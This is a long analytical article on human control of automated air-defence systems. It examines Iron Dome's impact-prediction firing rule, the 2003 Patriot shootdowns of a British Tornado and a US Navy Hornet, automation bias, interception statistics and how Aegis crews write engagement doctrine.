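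Its crew has a different job from the one in Baghdad. According to Watts and Bode, the operators assess and classify what is in the air and decide whether to activate the system, which then fires without further human involvement. They can quickly shut it down if it aims at the wrong target or the situation changes. The operators are therefore on the loop, and they make their main decision before any particular rocket arrives. The reported reaction time is four to five seconds, so a shutdown would more likely stop a second burst than the first. Watts and Bode's source for both the automatic fire and the shutdown is a paper from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, rather than the manufacturer or the air force, so the account is plausible but second-hand.

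### Iron Dome's rule: where will the rocket land?

Iron Dome entered service in 2011 to defend against rockets from Gaza and Lebanon. A battery has a radar, a control centre and three or four launchers, each holding up to 20 interceptor missiles called Tamir, according to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, an entry in the missile database of the think tank CSIS. The interceptors can manoeuvre, and they explode near the rocket instead of striking it.

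The radar detects a rocket soon after launch, and the computer predicts where it will land. If that point is in a protected area, such as a town or a base, the system proposes an interception. Otherwise, it lets the rocket land. This saves interceptors, which cost about $50,000 each, but it also means that protection depends mostly on the accuracy of the prediction.

Without air resistance, a rocket launched at speed *v* and angle *θ* lands at a distance of *v*² sin 2*θ* / *g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A rocket launched at 400 metres per second and 45 degrees therefore lands 160,000 / 9.81 ≈ 16,300 metres away. It climbs to about 4 km and is in the air for 58 seconds.

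If the radar measures the speed 1% too low, the rocket flies about 2% further than predicted, or 330 metres, because distance grows with the square of speed. If the nearest houses are 16.5 km from the launcher, the computer predicts an impact in a field 200 metres short of them and offers no interception, and the rocket hits the houses. An error of one degree in the measured heading would shift the predicted landing point about 285 metres sideways.

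The protected area therefore needs a margin, which uses more interceptors. For a round town with a radius of 2 km, a margin of 330 metres enlarges the protected area by about 36%. If rockets fall evenly, the battery will fire at about a third more of them, and all of these extra rockets would miss the town if the predictions were perfect. The alternative is to wait for a better prediction. At the top of the rocket's path, a 1% error in speed moves the landing point by only about 80 metres, but by then 29 of the 58 seconds of flight have passed.

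Crews cannot wait long when a rocket is fired from close by. On the same assumptions, a rocket that lands 5 km away is in the air for 32 seconds if it is launched at 45 degrees, but only 13 seconds if it is launched at 400 metres per second on a flat path. The radar needs some of that time to detect and track the rocket, and the interceptor needs some to reach it, so the crew has only what is left. Air resistance complicates these figures, particularly for home-made rockets, which do not all fly alike, but the trade-off between time and accuracy remains.

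People set the terms of this rule by choosing what counts as protected, where the batteries stand and how much doubt is enough to justify firing. An Israeli colonel told The Jerusalem Post in 2026 that they also choose the angle at which the radars search.

### What the Iron Dome officer does

Israeli soldiers consistently describe a person making the final decision. According to the IDF article *The Faces Behind the Success of the Iron Dome*, soldiers in the 2014 war had less than seven seconds to decide whether to intercept. Lieutenant O, an officer covering the Haifa region, says in The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams* that he approves each interceptor, sometimes with only three to five seconds to think. When he had longer to respond to a surveillance drone, he asked a superior for permission. Ynetnews writes that other officers "green-light" the launches.

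Other accounts emphasise automation. Israel Defense's *The Dome vs. the Qassam* describes most of the interception process as automatic, and *Iron Dome Shows AI's Risks and Rewards*, from the Washington policy institute CEPA, describes a system that acts within pre-programmed parameters. Both are more compatible with the soldiers' accounts than they seem, because the computer carries out most of the process before an officer decides whether to intercept. It detects the rocket, predicts its path, ignores it if it is heading for a field and otherwise recommends an interception.

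The officers are describing semi-automatic mode. The Israeli accounts do not establish whether crews ever use an automatic mode. Press reports that Iron Dome "fired" at something don't establish this either, because journalists use that wording whether a person or the system launched the interceptor.

Large attacks leave officers little time to approve each interception. A lieutenant who took over a southern battery on the morning of 7 October 2023 said Hamas fired about 3,000 rockets in four hours, or about one every five seconds across the country. In the 2021 fighting, as many as 130 came in a single attack. If Israel's ten batteries had shared those equally, each would have faced 13 at once, and an officer spending three to five seconds on each in turn would have needed 39 to 65 seconds, about as long as the rocket in the example is in the air. Some would have been heading for fields,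 and crews can divide the work, but approval at that pace still has to be close to reflex. The lieutenant said of 7 October that "it is all automatic in your head". Bode and Watts argue that automation leaves air-defence operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

### Machine-gun fire taken for rockets

On the night of 25 March 2018, Iron Dome misidentified heavy machine-gun fire from a Hamas live-fire exercise in Gaza as rockets heading for the Israeli community of Zikim, and fired interceptors at the bullets. *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* (Gross) reports about 20 interceptors, while *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) reports 10. Sirens sent thousands of people to shelters, and Israeli tanks then shelled two Hamas positions.

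Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, said the air force had made the system more sensitive because of unrest along the border. The firing rule helps explain the mistake, since bullets and rockets both follow a curved path to the ground and the system cannot distinguish them by their predicted landing points. It needs another filter, such as the strength of the radar echo, and raising the sensitivity weakens that filter.

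A person was supposed to be the other filter. Haimovich told Israel Hayom (2018) that "the system engaged because it's calibrated to be overly sensitive", and in the same briefing said that the troops had exercised discretion. Zitun, in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, quotes him as saying that "we had five seconds to decide". He also insisted there had been no human error. If officers approved the launches, they approved firing missiles at bullets, which most people would call an error, though a forgivable one. They had only the computer's track to go on, and they had the same reason as the programmers to fire when in doubt, because a wasted interceptor costs money and a missed rocket may kill a family. A human check adds little when the person sees the same data as the computer and weighs the risks as its programmers did.

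A similar launch happened in November 2015, soon after an upgrade made the system more sensitive. Gunfire inside Gaza led a battery near Ashkelon to launch an interceptor, which exploded in mid-air when it turned out to have no target, according to Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015). The Jerusalem Post's *Rocket alert sirens sound near Gaza border* reported that on another occasion the army blamed an "incorrect identification".

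Haimovich said that in quiet times he would intercept things he would let through in an emergency. That is sensible, since a battery under heavy attack has to save its missiles, but it means the "fixed" rule is looser on a calm night, when a false launch is most likely to be the only launch.

### Interception rates

Israeli officials usually put Iron Dome's success rate at 90% or more. Daniel Gold, the general who founded the programme, put it at 96% in The Week's *'Iron Dome had 96 pc success'* (2023). Lieutenant O and fellow officers said about 90%. Israel Today's *Everything You Wanted Know About Israel’s Iron Dome* gives a rate of over 80% for an earlier round of fighting, counting only rockets that would have hit population centres.

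That restriction matters a great deal. On 11 May 2023, two days into a round of fighting with militants in Gaza, the Israeli military announced 260 interceptions and a rate of 91%, as reported by The Times of Israel (2023). The figure included David's Sling, a longer-range system. The same 260 interceptions are a much smaller share of all the rockets:

| Rockets counted | Number | Share intercepted |
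|---|---|---|
| All that militants launched | 866 | 30% |
| Those that crossed the border | 672 | 39% |
| Those heading for populated areas | about 286 (260 / 0.91) | 91% |

The last row is the fairest measure of the weapon, because it isn't meant to shoot at rockets bound for empty fields. But the total of 286 comes from the defenders' own judgement of where each rocket would have landed. A rocket that the computer wrongly predicted would miss a town could be missing from the total, unless somebody corrected the count after it hit.

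Critics also question whether "intercepted" rockets have had their warheads destroyed. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, argued from videos of the 2012 and 2014 fighting that most interceptors met their rockets at the wrong angle to destroy the warhead, which would put the true rate far below the official one. Smoke trails filmed from the ground are weak evidence about a warhead several kilometres up, but outsiders cannot check the military's engagement records either. Low casualties don't prove a high interception rate, because sirens and shelters also save people. Most of the rockets that Iron Dome engages probably do no serious damage, as the official rates imply, but a precise figure such as 96% deserves less trust.

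### Harm from failures, interceptors and debris

Iron Dome's best-known failure in that round of fighting came the same evening, when a rocket from Gaza hit an apartment building in Rehovot, south of Tel Aviv, killing one person and injuring others. The system had fired but failed to stop the rocket because of a technical malfunction, a military spokesman said, according to The Jerusalem Post. The death does not count as one from Iron Dome's fire because the rocket caused it.

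Sometimes the defences do not fire. In March 2026 two Hezbollah missiles hit central Israel without being intercepted or setting off sirens. One damaged a daycare centre in Ramle and lightly wounded 14 people, and the other wounded two, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF finds ‘isolated failure’ allowed 2 Hezbollah rockets to impact without sirens* (2026). The military called it an "isolated failure" but did not say in that report which defence system was at fault.

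Interceptors and wreckage also fall on the people the weapons are meant to protect. A burst near a rocket breaks it into pieces that still fall, and DW, the German broadcaster, warns that this debris can do considerable damage. In Ynetnews' *Vigilant to threat from Iran*, an Israeli major stressed after the 2025 war with Iran that being able to intercept missile fragments was important. In December 2023 a failed interceptor crashed in central Israel during a barrage aimed at Tel Aviv, and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported no injuries.

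It is often hard to tell whose missile hit. On 22 June 2025, something struck a public square in Haifa and lightly hurt three people. Fabian (2025), a military correspondent, reported that the military first suspected a failed interceptor, then found that it was an Iranian ballistic missile its sensors had not detected properly. Airwars (2026), a monitoring group, could not establish whether an Iranian missile or an Israeli interceptor caused an injury in Tirat Carmel, near Haifa, on 28 February 2026. Both cases occurred during wars with Iran, whose ballistic missiles Israel counters mainly with its longer-range defences.

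One death is traceable to Iron Dome's own fire. On 25 August 2024, during a large Hezbollah attack, an interceptor launched at a drone hit an Israeli patrol boat off the northern coast. It killed David Moshe Ben Shitrit, a 21-year-old sailor, and wounded two others, according to The Times of Israel's *Israeli Navy sailor killed, two hurt by interceptor missile amid Hezbollah attack*. Israel National News reported that the navy and air force inquiry suspected a rare malfunction had made the missile switch targets in flight from the drone to the boat. Ynetnews added that investigators were also considering shrapnel as the cause of the fatal wounds. These were early findings, but the death counts as confirmed because the interceptor killed him in either case.

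The reports do not give the firing mode. If an officer approved the launch, as Israeli crews describe, he approved a shot at a drone, and the missile's guidance then selected the target it hit. A Tamir's flight can end early, as it did when an interceptor exploded in mid-air in 2015, though Ynetnews did not say whether a person or the missile's programming ended that flight. To save the boat, somebody would have had to notice the change of course and react in the last seconds of the flight.

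## Patriot and the aircraft it shot down in Iraq in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, which climb in a high arc and then fall on their target. A battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control station on a truck. Three soldiers crew the station: a tactical control officer, an assistant and a communications operator (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*). A battalion command post, the Information and Coordination Central, oversees several batteries.

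The United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot units for the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Their crews fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and apparently destroyed them all, but they also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Phalanx and Iron Dome crews often have only a few seconds to act. One of the Patriot crews that shot down an allied aircraft had about a minute, so it failed to catch the mistake for reasons other than a lack of time.

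### Firing rules from a nuclear defence

Patriot has semi-automatic and automatic modes for firing, and a separate setting for identification. In one identification mode soldiers label each track themselves, and in another the computer does it (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). A soldier in semi-automatic mode may therefore be approving a shot at something that only the computer has identified.

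The fullest account of where Patriot's automatic mode came from is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years. Hawley recalls asking one of the main contractor's engineers about the mode's firing logic. The engineer told him that it was adapted from the logic of Safeguard, America's first working defence against ballistic missiles. The army deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s, and the United States then gave it up under an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Safeguard was designed to meet the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space, and its computer ran most of the battle once somebody gave it permission to start.

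Such rules work poorly outside the setting they were written for, because the right threshold for firing depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If *W* is the harm from shooting at something harmless, *M* is the harm from letting an attacker through, and *p* is the probability that an object is hostile, then firing has the lower expected harm when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*). If a nuclear warhead getting through is 999 times as bad as a wasted interceptor, it makes sense to fire at anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being hostile. If shooting down a friendly crew is as bad as letting a conventional missile through, the threshold is 50%. Whoever writes the firing criteria makes this trade-off by choosing how broad they are, even if the software never calculates a probability.

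Patriot also works at lower altitudes than Safeguard, where there are many more aircraft and more ways to mistake one object for another. Hawley calls its firing logic "brittle", meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. He also criticises the automatic mode as "all-or-none", because once a crew switches it on, they can let it run or stop it but have few other ways to influence how it chooses and engages targets.

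The engineer Thomas Sheridan ranked automation on a ten-step scale, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) reproduce in *The Human Side of Automation*. At the fifth step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At the sixth, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. Patriot's two modes correspond roughly to these steps, so switching modes moves a crew only one step along the scale but determines whether the system fires if the crew does nothing.

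The army knew about the problem at first, and when Patriot entered service in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Studies that Hawley worked on supported that advice for aircraft. The army then upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage every step, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the army was delighted with Patriot and went on to reduce the training and experience of its crews. Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002 its official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

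The success that earned this trust may not have been real. After the war, congressional and independent analysts concluded that Patriot might have missed every Scud it fired at, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Hawley does not discuss that dispute, and his argument does not depend on it. He had objected to the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. Twelve years later, a technical specialist on the army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

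### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both men aboard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names them as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator.

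The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar signals, apparently coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an IFF query and received no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

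The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A jet descending towards an air base near the battery met them. The board thought the criteria should have been far tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

An IFF reply would have prevented both the wrong label and the shot. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's IFF equipment before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but there was no firm evidence that the equipment responded to any query during the mission. The board's best explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Procedures existed for aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew could not follow them without knowing about the fault.

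The battery's own IFF equipment could send queries in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that every coalition aircraft was using. A power failure on the Tornado might have stopped it replying in either mode, so the codes would not necessarily have saved it, but the board counted their absence as a contributory factor.

An aircraft's failure to answer a Mode 4 identification query was poor evidence that it was hostile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. UPI (2003) reported more than 1,000 aircraft over Iraq every day. If 1% of them had failed to answer, that would have been at least ten friendly aircraft a day.

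The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic. Planners had not allowed for the Patriots' positions when they set the return route for aircraft.

The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed as it descended, and the computer would probably have relabelled it. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their practice had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, also investigated. It found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

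Almost everything except the Tornado's IFF worked as designed. The radar tracked a real object, the software applied its criteria correctly, the soldiers followed their rules, and the missile hit its target. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the accident, McCarthy (2013) uses the case to argue that safety depends on how a system's parts interact and that reliable parts do not guarantee it.

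### Who fired at the Tornado?

Many accounts treat this as a case of automatic fire. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, wrote that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time and fired unless a person overrode them. Hawley's account gives this some support, because he describes a change after the Tornado was shot down that let batteries "remain" in automatic mode.

According to the British summary, however, the crew launched the missile, had a minute to decide whether to engage, and would probably have saved the aircraft by delaying fire. This suggests that Patriot was not in automatic mode, in which a crew's hesitation does not delay the launch. Kahn and colleagues also write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified track. That description fits the Tornado much better than the American jet shot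 down ten days later.

The word "autonomous" causes part of the confusion. The British summary lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors, meaning that the battery was working without its battalion. FlightGlobal (2004) reworded this as a battery "operating in autonomous mode", though it explained that the reason was missing communications equipment. A reader who knows the debate about autonomous weapons could easily take the phrase to mean that the computer fired.

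The accounts may be compatible. Hawley writes that the batteries in the later shooting were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that automatic fire could be on for ballistic missiles alone. With that setting, a person would still have had to order a shot at an anti-radiation missile. This is an inference, and the British summary does not name a mode. But a soldier most probably ordered the shot because the computer had mislabelled the target, so these two deaths should be counted among those that people ordered.

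### The F-16 and the standby order

The next day, 24 March, the radar of an American Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to AP. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had feared an attack by this kind of missile.

Pilots had become wary of Patriot by then. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth on crews who dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called frantically for help when a Patriot radar locked on to them. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the battery's soldiers had taken cover from mortar fire and left the equipment on automatic. If so, nobody was supervising the system, but the site gives no source and the official statements do not mention this.

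After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They told batteries to stay in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still track and choose targets, but it had no launcher ready to fire.

Under this arrangement a missile launched when three things were true: automatic mode was on, a track qualified as a target, and a launcher was ready. Automatic mode was always on, so people controlled the launch through the readiness of the launchers. An order to make the launchers ready fired a missile if a qualifying track was already on the screen, but did nothing visible if the sky was empty. An officer was most likely to want his launchers ready when a threatening track had just appeared, which was when the order was most dangerous.

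### Lieutenant White's Hornet

On 2 April 2003 two US Navy F/A-18 Hornets were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, was flying one of them. In his last e-mail home he had named American Patriots as one of his main concerns.

Central Command's findings appear in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the Navy jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it and the unit it was protecting were the target. This agreement made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles.

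Agreement between radars is good evidence only if their errors are independent. If each of two radars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a false missile at a given moment, and their errors are independent, the chance that both do so is about 1 in a million. If a single cause misleads both, the second report adds almost no evidence. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. On his account, the crew fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the computer had not mistaken the jet for one. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own seeker as it nears the target. It searched for a ballistic missile and found White's jet instead.

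Hawley also gives a different version of the order, in which the tactical director at the command post said, "Bring your launchers to ready," and meant only that the crews should prepare. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired. Riggs (2004) supports this version in *Blue On Blue*, a television report that relies partly on unnamed military sources. He writes that the order in effect "cocked the gun" and set off an automated launch of two missiles.

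Central Command's summary says an officer chose to fire, but according to Hawley and Riggs nobody did, which would make White's death the clearest case of automatic fire among the three. Hawley's version is more convincing because he studied the shootings separately for the Army Research Laboratory and explains the mechanism in detail, while the published summary left out how the operators had been fooled. Neither account can be confirmed with certainty, because Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working.

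According to Hawley, an army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, because he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch and could have done so. Hawley considered this judgment hindsight. Central Command said publicly that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### When people did stop it

Riggs, who had been embedded with the battalion before the invasion, describes several shots that people prevented. At a camp in Kuwait, soldiers were watching the symbol of an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly fired at a Navy F-18. False tracks had become so common that the battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. A battery in Jordan had experienced the same problem earlier, but an internal army report found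 that nobody had told the units in Kuwait.

On the night that White died, the radar symbol for the other Hornet also changed to that of a ballistic missile. A battery about 100 miles further south had orders to launch, but its officers, who were not in immediate danger, took time to examine the flight data and held fire. The battery that shot down White could see the same data at the press of a button, including whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but it fired its interceptors before anyone could look. The check might have failed there if the track was a phantom whose recorded speed had little to do with the jet's.

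The next day that battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire alone, but its officers did nothing because they no longer trusted the system.

The soldiers in the vans could override Patriot. They did so when they had time to check, or when something outside the automatic process, a shouting contractor or the previous night's events, gave them a reason to doubt the screen. The crew that fired on White had neither the time nor such a reason. They expected missiles with chemical warheads around Karbala, and the computer had just shown a missile about to land on them.

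### Two in eleven

Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft in the war, so 18% of their engagements were friendly fire. According to Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, the crews did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where the computer predicted they would land. Iron Dome also uses predicted impact points to decide whether to fire.

A Patriot officer gave a much more favourable figure at the time. In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, he said that coalition aircraft had flown more than 15,800 sorties, or individual flights, over Iraq by mid-April, and that Patriot had not engaged 99.8% of them. His percentage was too low, because two aircraft in 15,800 sorties gives 99.99%.

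His figure measures how likely Patriot is to shoot at a pilot who takes off. A soldier at the console needs to know how likely it is that a target the computer identifies as an enemy missile really is one. These probabilities can be very different when real missiles are rare.

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties over the 30 days of the war and nine missile engagements, and called this "a 4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio". Let *f* be the probability that Patriot fires on any one friendly flight. Over *N* flights it will fire on about *fN* of them. If it also engages *M* real missiles, the friendly share of its engagements is *fN* / (*fN* + *M*). With 41,000 flights and nine missiles, that gives:

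| Patriot fires on one friendly flight in | Friendly aircraft engaged | Friendly share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 451,000 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 41,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 20,500 (the 2003 rate) | 2 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 41 | 82% |

Patriot fired on one in every 20,500 friendly flights. If it had fired on one in every 1,000, it would still have seemed very safe to pilots, but four in five of its engagements would have been against its own side. To reduce the share of engagements against friendly aircraft to 1%, the army would have had to make Patriot 22 times less likely to fire on a friendly flight than it actually was.

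Under a heavy attack, with 900 real missiles among the 41,000 flights, the same weapon would still fire on two friendly aircraft, but they would make up only 0.2% of its engagements. Safeguard's designers could expect conditions like these or better, since hardly any friendly aircraft would have been near the edge of space. The error rate that was serious in Iraq would have been trivial in the war they planned for.

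These figures are rough. Many flights never came near a Patriot, so the risk to those that did was higher than 1 in 20,500. But several radars could observe the same flight, and the Defense Science Board estimated that possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so the error rate per sighting was lower still.

A smaller share of missile symbols than of engagements involved real missiles, because crews rejected most of the false symbols. Riggs writes of hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200 false tracks and 15 real missiles, a missile symbol had about a 7% chance of being genuine. The army had trained its crews to trust the system without question, although a sceptical soldier who knew only those numbers would have assumed that the next missile symbol was false.

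That soldier might also have died, because in a real attack waiting for more data can let the missile land. None of the nine missiles that crews engaged hurt anyone. This is why the Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success" overall, while finding that its largely automatic operating method was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. It recommended more control by operators and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Corridors reduce the number of friendly flights that a battery has to judge, which lowers *N* in the formula without any improvement to the software.

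### Why watching is hard

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked researchers how to keep a crew alert at the right moment. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn studying the shootings, reading the investigations and watching Patriot crews train.

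Most of the findings were already familiar from research on cockpits and control rooms. Automation changes an operator's work from doing a task to supervising a computer that does it, and people are bad at supervising. One reason is that vigilance, the ability to stay alert for a rare event, takes considerable mental effort, and few people can sustain it for long.

Operators come to trust a system that is right shift after shift, and they check its answers less because checking feels like a waste of time. Kahn and colleagues define *automation bias* as over-reliance on an automated system. They distinguish errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine did not alert them, from errors of commission, where people follow its wrong advice. Approving the shot at the Tornado was an error of commission.

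Operators who no longer identify tracks by hand also gradually lose the ability to do it, and with it the *situational awareness* that a good decision needs. Psychologists use that term for noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Someone who has been out of the process for hours has to rebuild this awareness before intervening, as a Patriot crew tried to do during Vane's minute of panic.

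Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) describe a Catch-22 in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. Designers automate a task because they think the computer will do it better than a person, then keep a person there to notice when the computer is wrong. But the computer fails in unusual cases, which the person has practised least. They therefore say that human control is real only if the person consciously decides to shoot, rather than going along with a recommendation.

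Hawley has since written that an automated system in the hands of a badly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". The Tornado shootdown is the strongest evidence for this. A soldier probably had to authorise the shot, and doing nothing would have saved the aircraft, but the crew fired, as an automatic battery would have done. In practice, there was almost no difference between having a soldier in the loop and having one on the loop.

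Bode and Watts, whose study includes Patriot, argue that an operator must know how the system chooses targets and where it goes wrong, understand the surrounding situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. They want these requirements written into international law. The crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions. They had not learned to spot false alarms, had no wider picture of the airspace, and had been trained to trust the computer.

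Soldiers themselves have shown some resistance to this explanation. Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission. On a scale where 8 was worst, an incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9, the highest of the eight. Automation bias averaged 3.0, second from bottom. The warrant officers, who are the technical specialists, worried about it more than the others.

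This does not refute Hawley. A person who trusts a machine too much is unlikely to list excessive trust as a problem, and the researchers suspected that the soldiers who knew the system best saw the danger soonest. The sample was also too small for firm comparisons. But the ranking suggests that teaching crews how the computer classifies aircraft would be a more practical remedy than telling them to be sceptical, because a soldier who does not know what makes it label a jet as a missile has no basis for choosing which labels to doubt.

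Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode. He accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm people who had to approve every shot, and he warns that operators can also trust a system too little and interfere when they should let it work. He objects that the army used a mode designed for such salvos in a different situation, with crews who did not understand the difference.

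### Firing authority and training since 2003

The quickest change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, withdrew the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. An Air Force controller had to approve every shot, and there were no more Patriot launches in that war. The person deciding now had a much better view of friendly aircraft, but getting approval took time. Ignoring air resistance, a ballistic missile with a range of 100 km is in the air for about 143 seconds. In that time the radar has to find it, somebody has to relay the request and the answer, and the interceptor has to reach it. Hawley thought that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that the coalition was lucky that Iraq had stopped firing missiles. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

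The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists technical changes, including satellite radio for the battalion command posts and better software for classifying objects. For aircraft, Britain recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a query and reply between each aircraft and a controller after take-off. Either would have given the Tornado's crew a chance to learn that their IFF was not working.

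The army also rewrote parts of its training, so crews now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's labels. Hawley thinks the most important change is the army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. He is much less impressed by the rest. Courses had not become substantially longer, soldiers still moved on before they became expert, and in tests of new software the same kinds of mistake recurred whenever events did not follow the script. When Drzymala and colleagues asked soldiers which skill would help them most, the most common answer (eight of 31) was knowledge of the system.

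Little is public about how crews have used the modes in 2025 and 2026. In November 2024 Kahn and colleagues still described automatic engagement as one of Patriot's working modes. They contrasted the army's habits with those of the US Navy, whose sailors can keep identifying tracks by hand while Aegis is in an automatic setting. But their evidence that the army prefers automatic mode dates mostly from the years around the Iraq war, and the 2002 guidance may no longer apply. The Defense Science Board had expected a successor to absorb Patriot completely by about 2015, but this did not happen. Patriot crews now work with later software and must identify far more varied targets than the nine Iraqi missiles of 2003.

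## Aegis: two shootings that people ordered

In the late 1960s the Pentagon considered developing one air-defence system for both the army and the navy, but dropped the idea as impractical. The army's project became Patriot and the navy's became Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes them as very similar weapons that the services used in very different ways. Patriot crews in Iraq normally fought with the system set to fire automatically, while on an Aegis ship an officer normally orders every missile launch.

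Aegis ships have fired at the wrong aircraft even when a person gave the order. On 3 July 1988 the captain of USS *Vincennes* ordered the shot that destroyed an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, after the crew misread accurate data. In December 2024 the captain of USS *Gettysburg* ordered two shots at US Navy jets when the crew believed faulty data.

Aegis gives a crew more time than the guns do. Its main radar, SPY, steers its beams electronically, so it can search, track and guide missiles at once, and can follow more than 100 targets. The interceptor in both shootings was the Standard Missile 2 (SM-2), which can hit an aircraft dozens of kilometres away. The crew may see an aircraft on their screens for several minutes before it comes close enough to cause concern.

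### Rules that the crew writes

Unlike a Phalanx crew, which can adjust a few limits in a rule that engineers wrote, an Aegis crew writes whole if–then rules and loads them at a console. The navy calls these rules *doctrine statements*. According to Montgomery, the "if" part can refer to a track's range, bearing, height, speed, course, predicted closest approach, assigned identity and IFF reply, and to whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water.

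Before a deployment, the crew collects the characteristics of the weapons it is likely to meet and writes statements to match, some of them general and some for a single threat. It should revise them whenever the ship moves to another region. The navy keeps the real statements secret, but an invented one for sea-skimming missiles might read like this in plain language:

> If an airborne track is within 20 nautical miles of the ship, below 1,000 feet, faster than 350 knots and will pass within 2 nautical miles of the ship on its present course, and it has no friendly label and has not answered an IFF query, then fire two missiles at it.

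The instruction after "then" determines whether the system can kill someone without further human action, and the crew could change it while keeping all seven conditions. "Then label it hostile" would leave the remaining steps to people, and "then alert the operators" would produce a recommendation.

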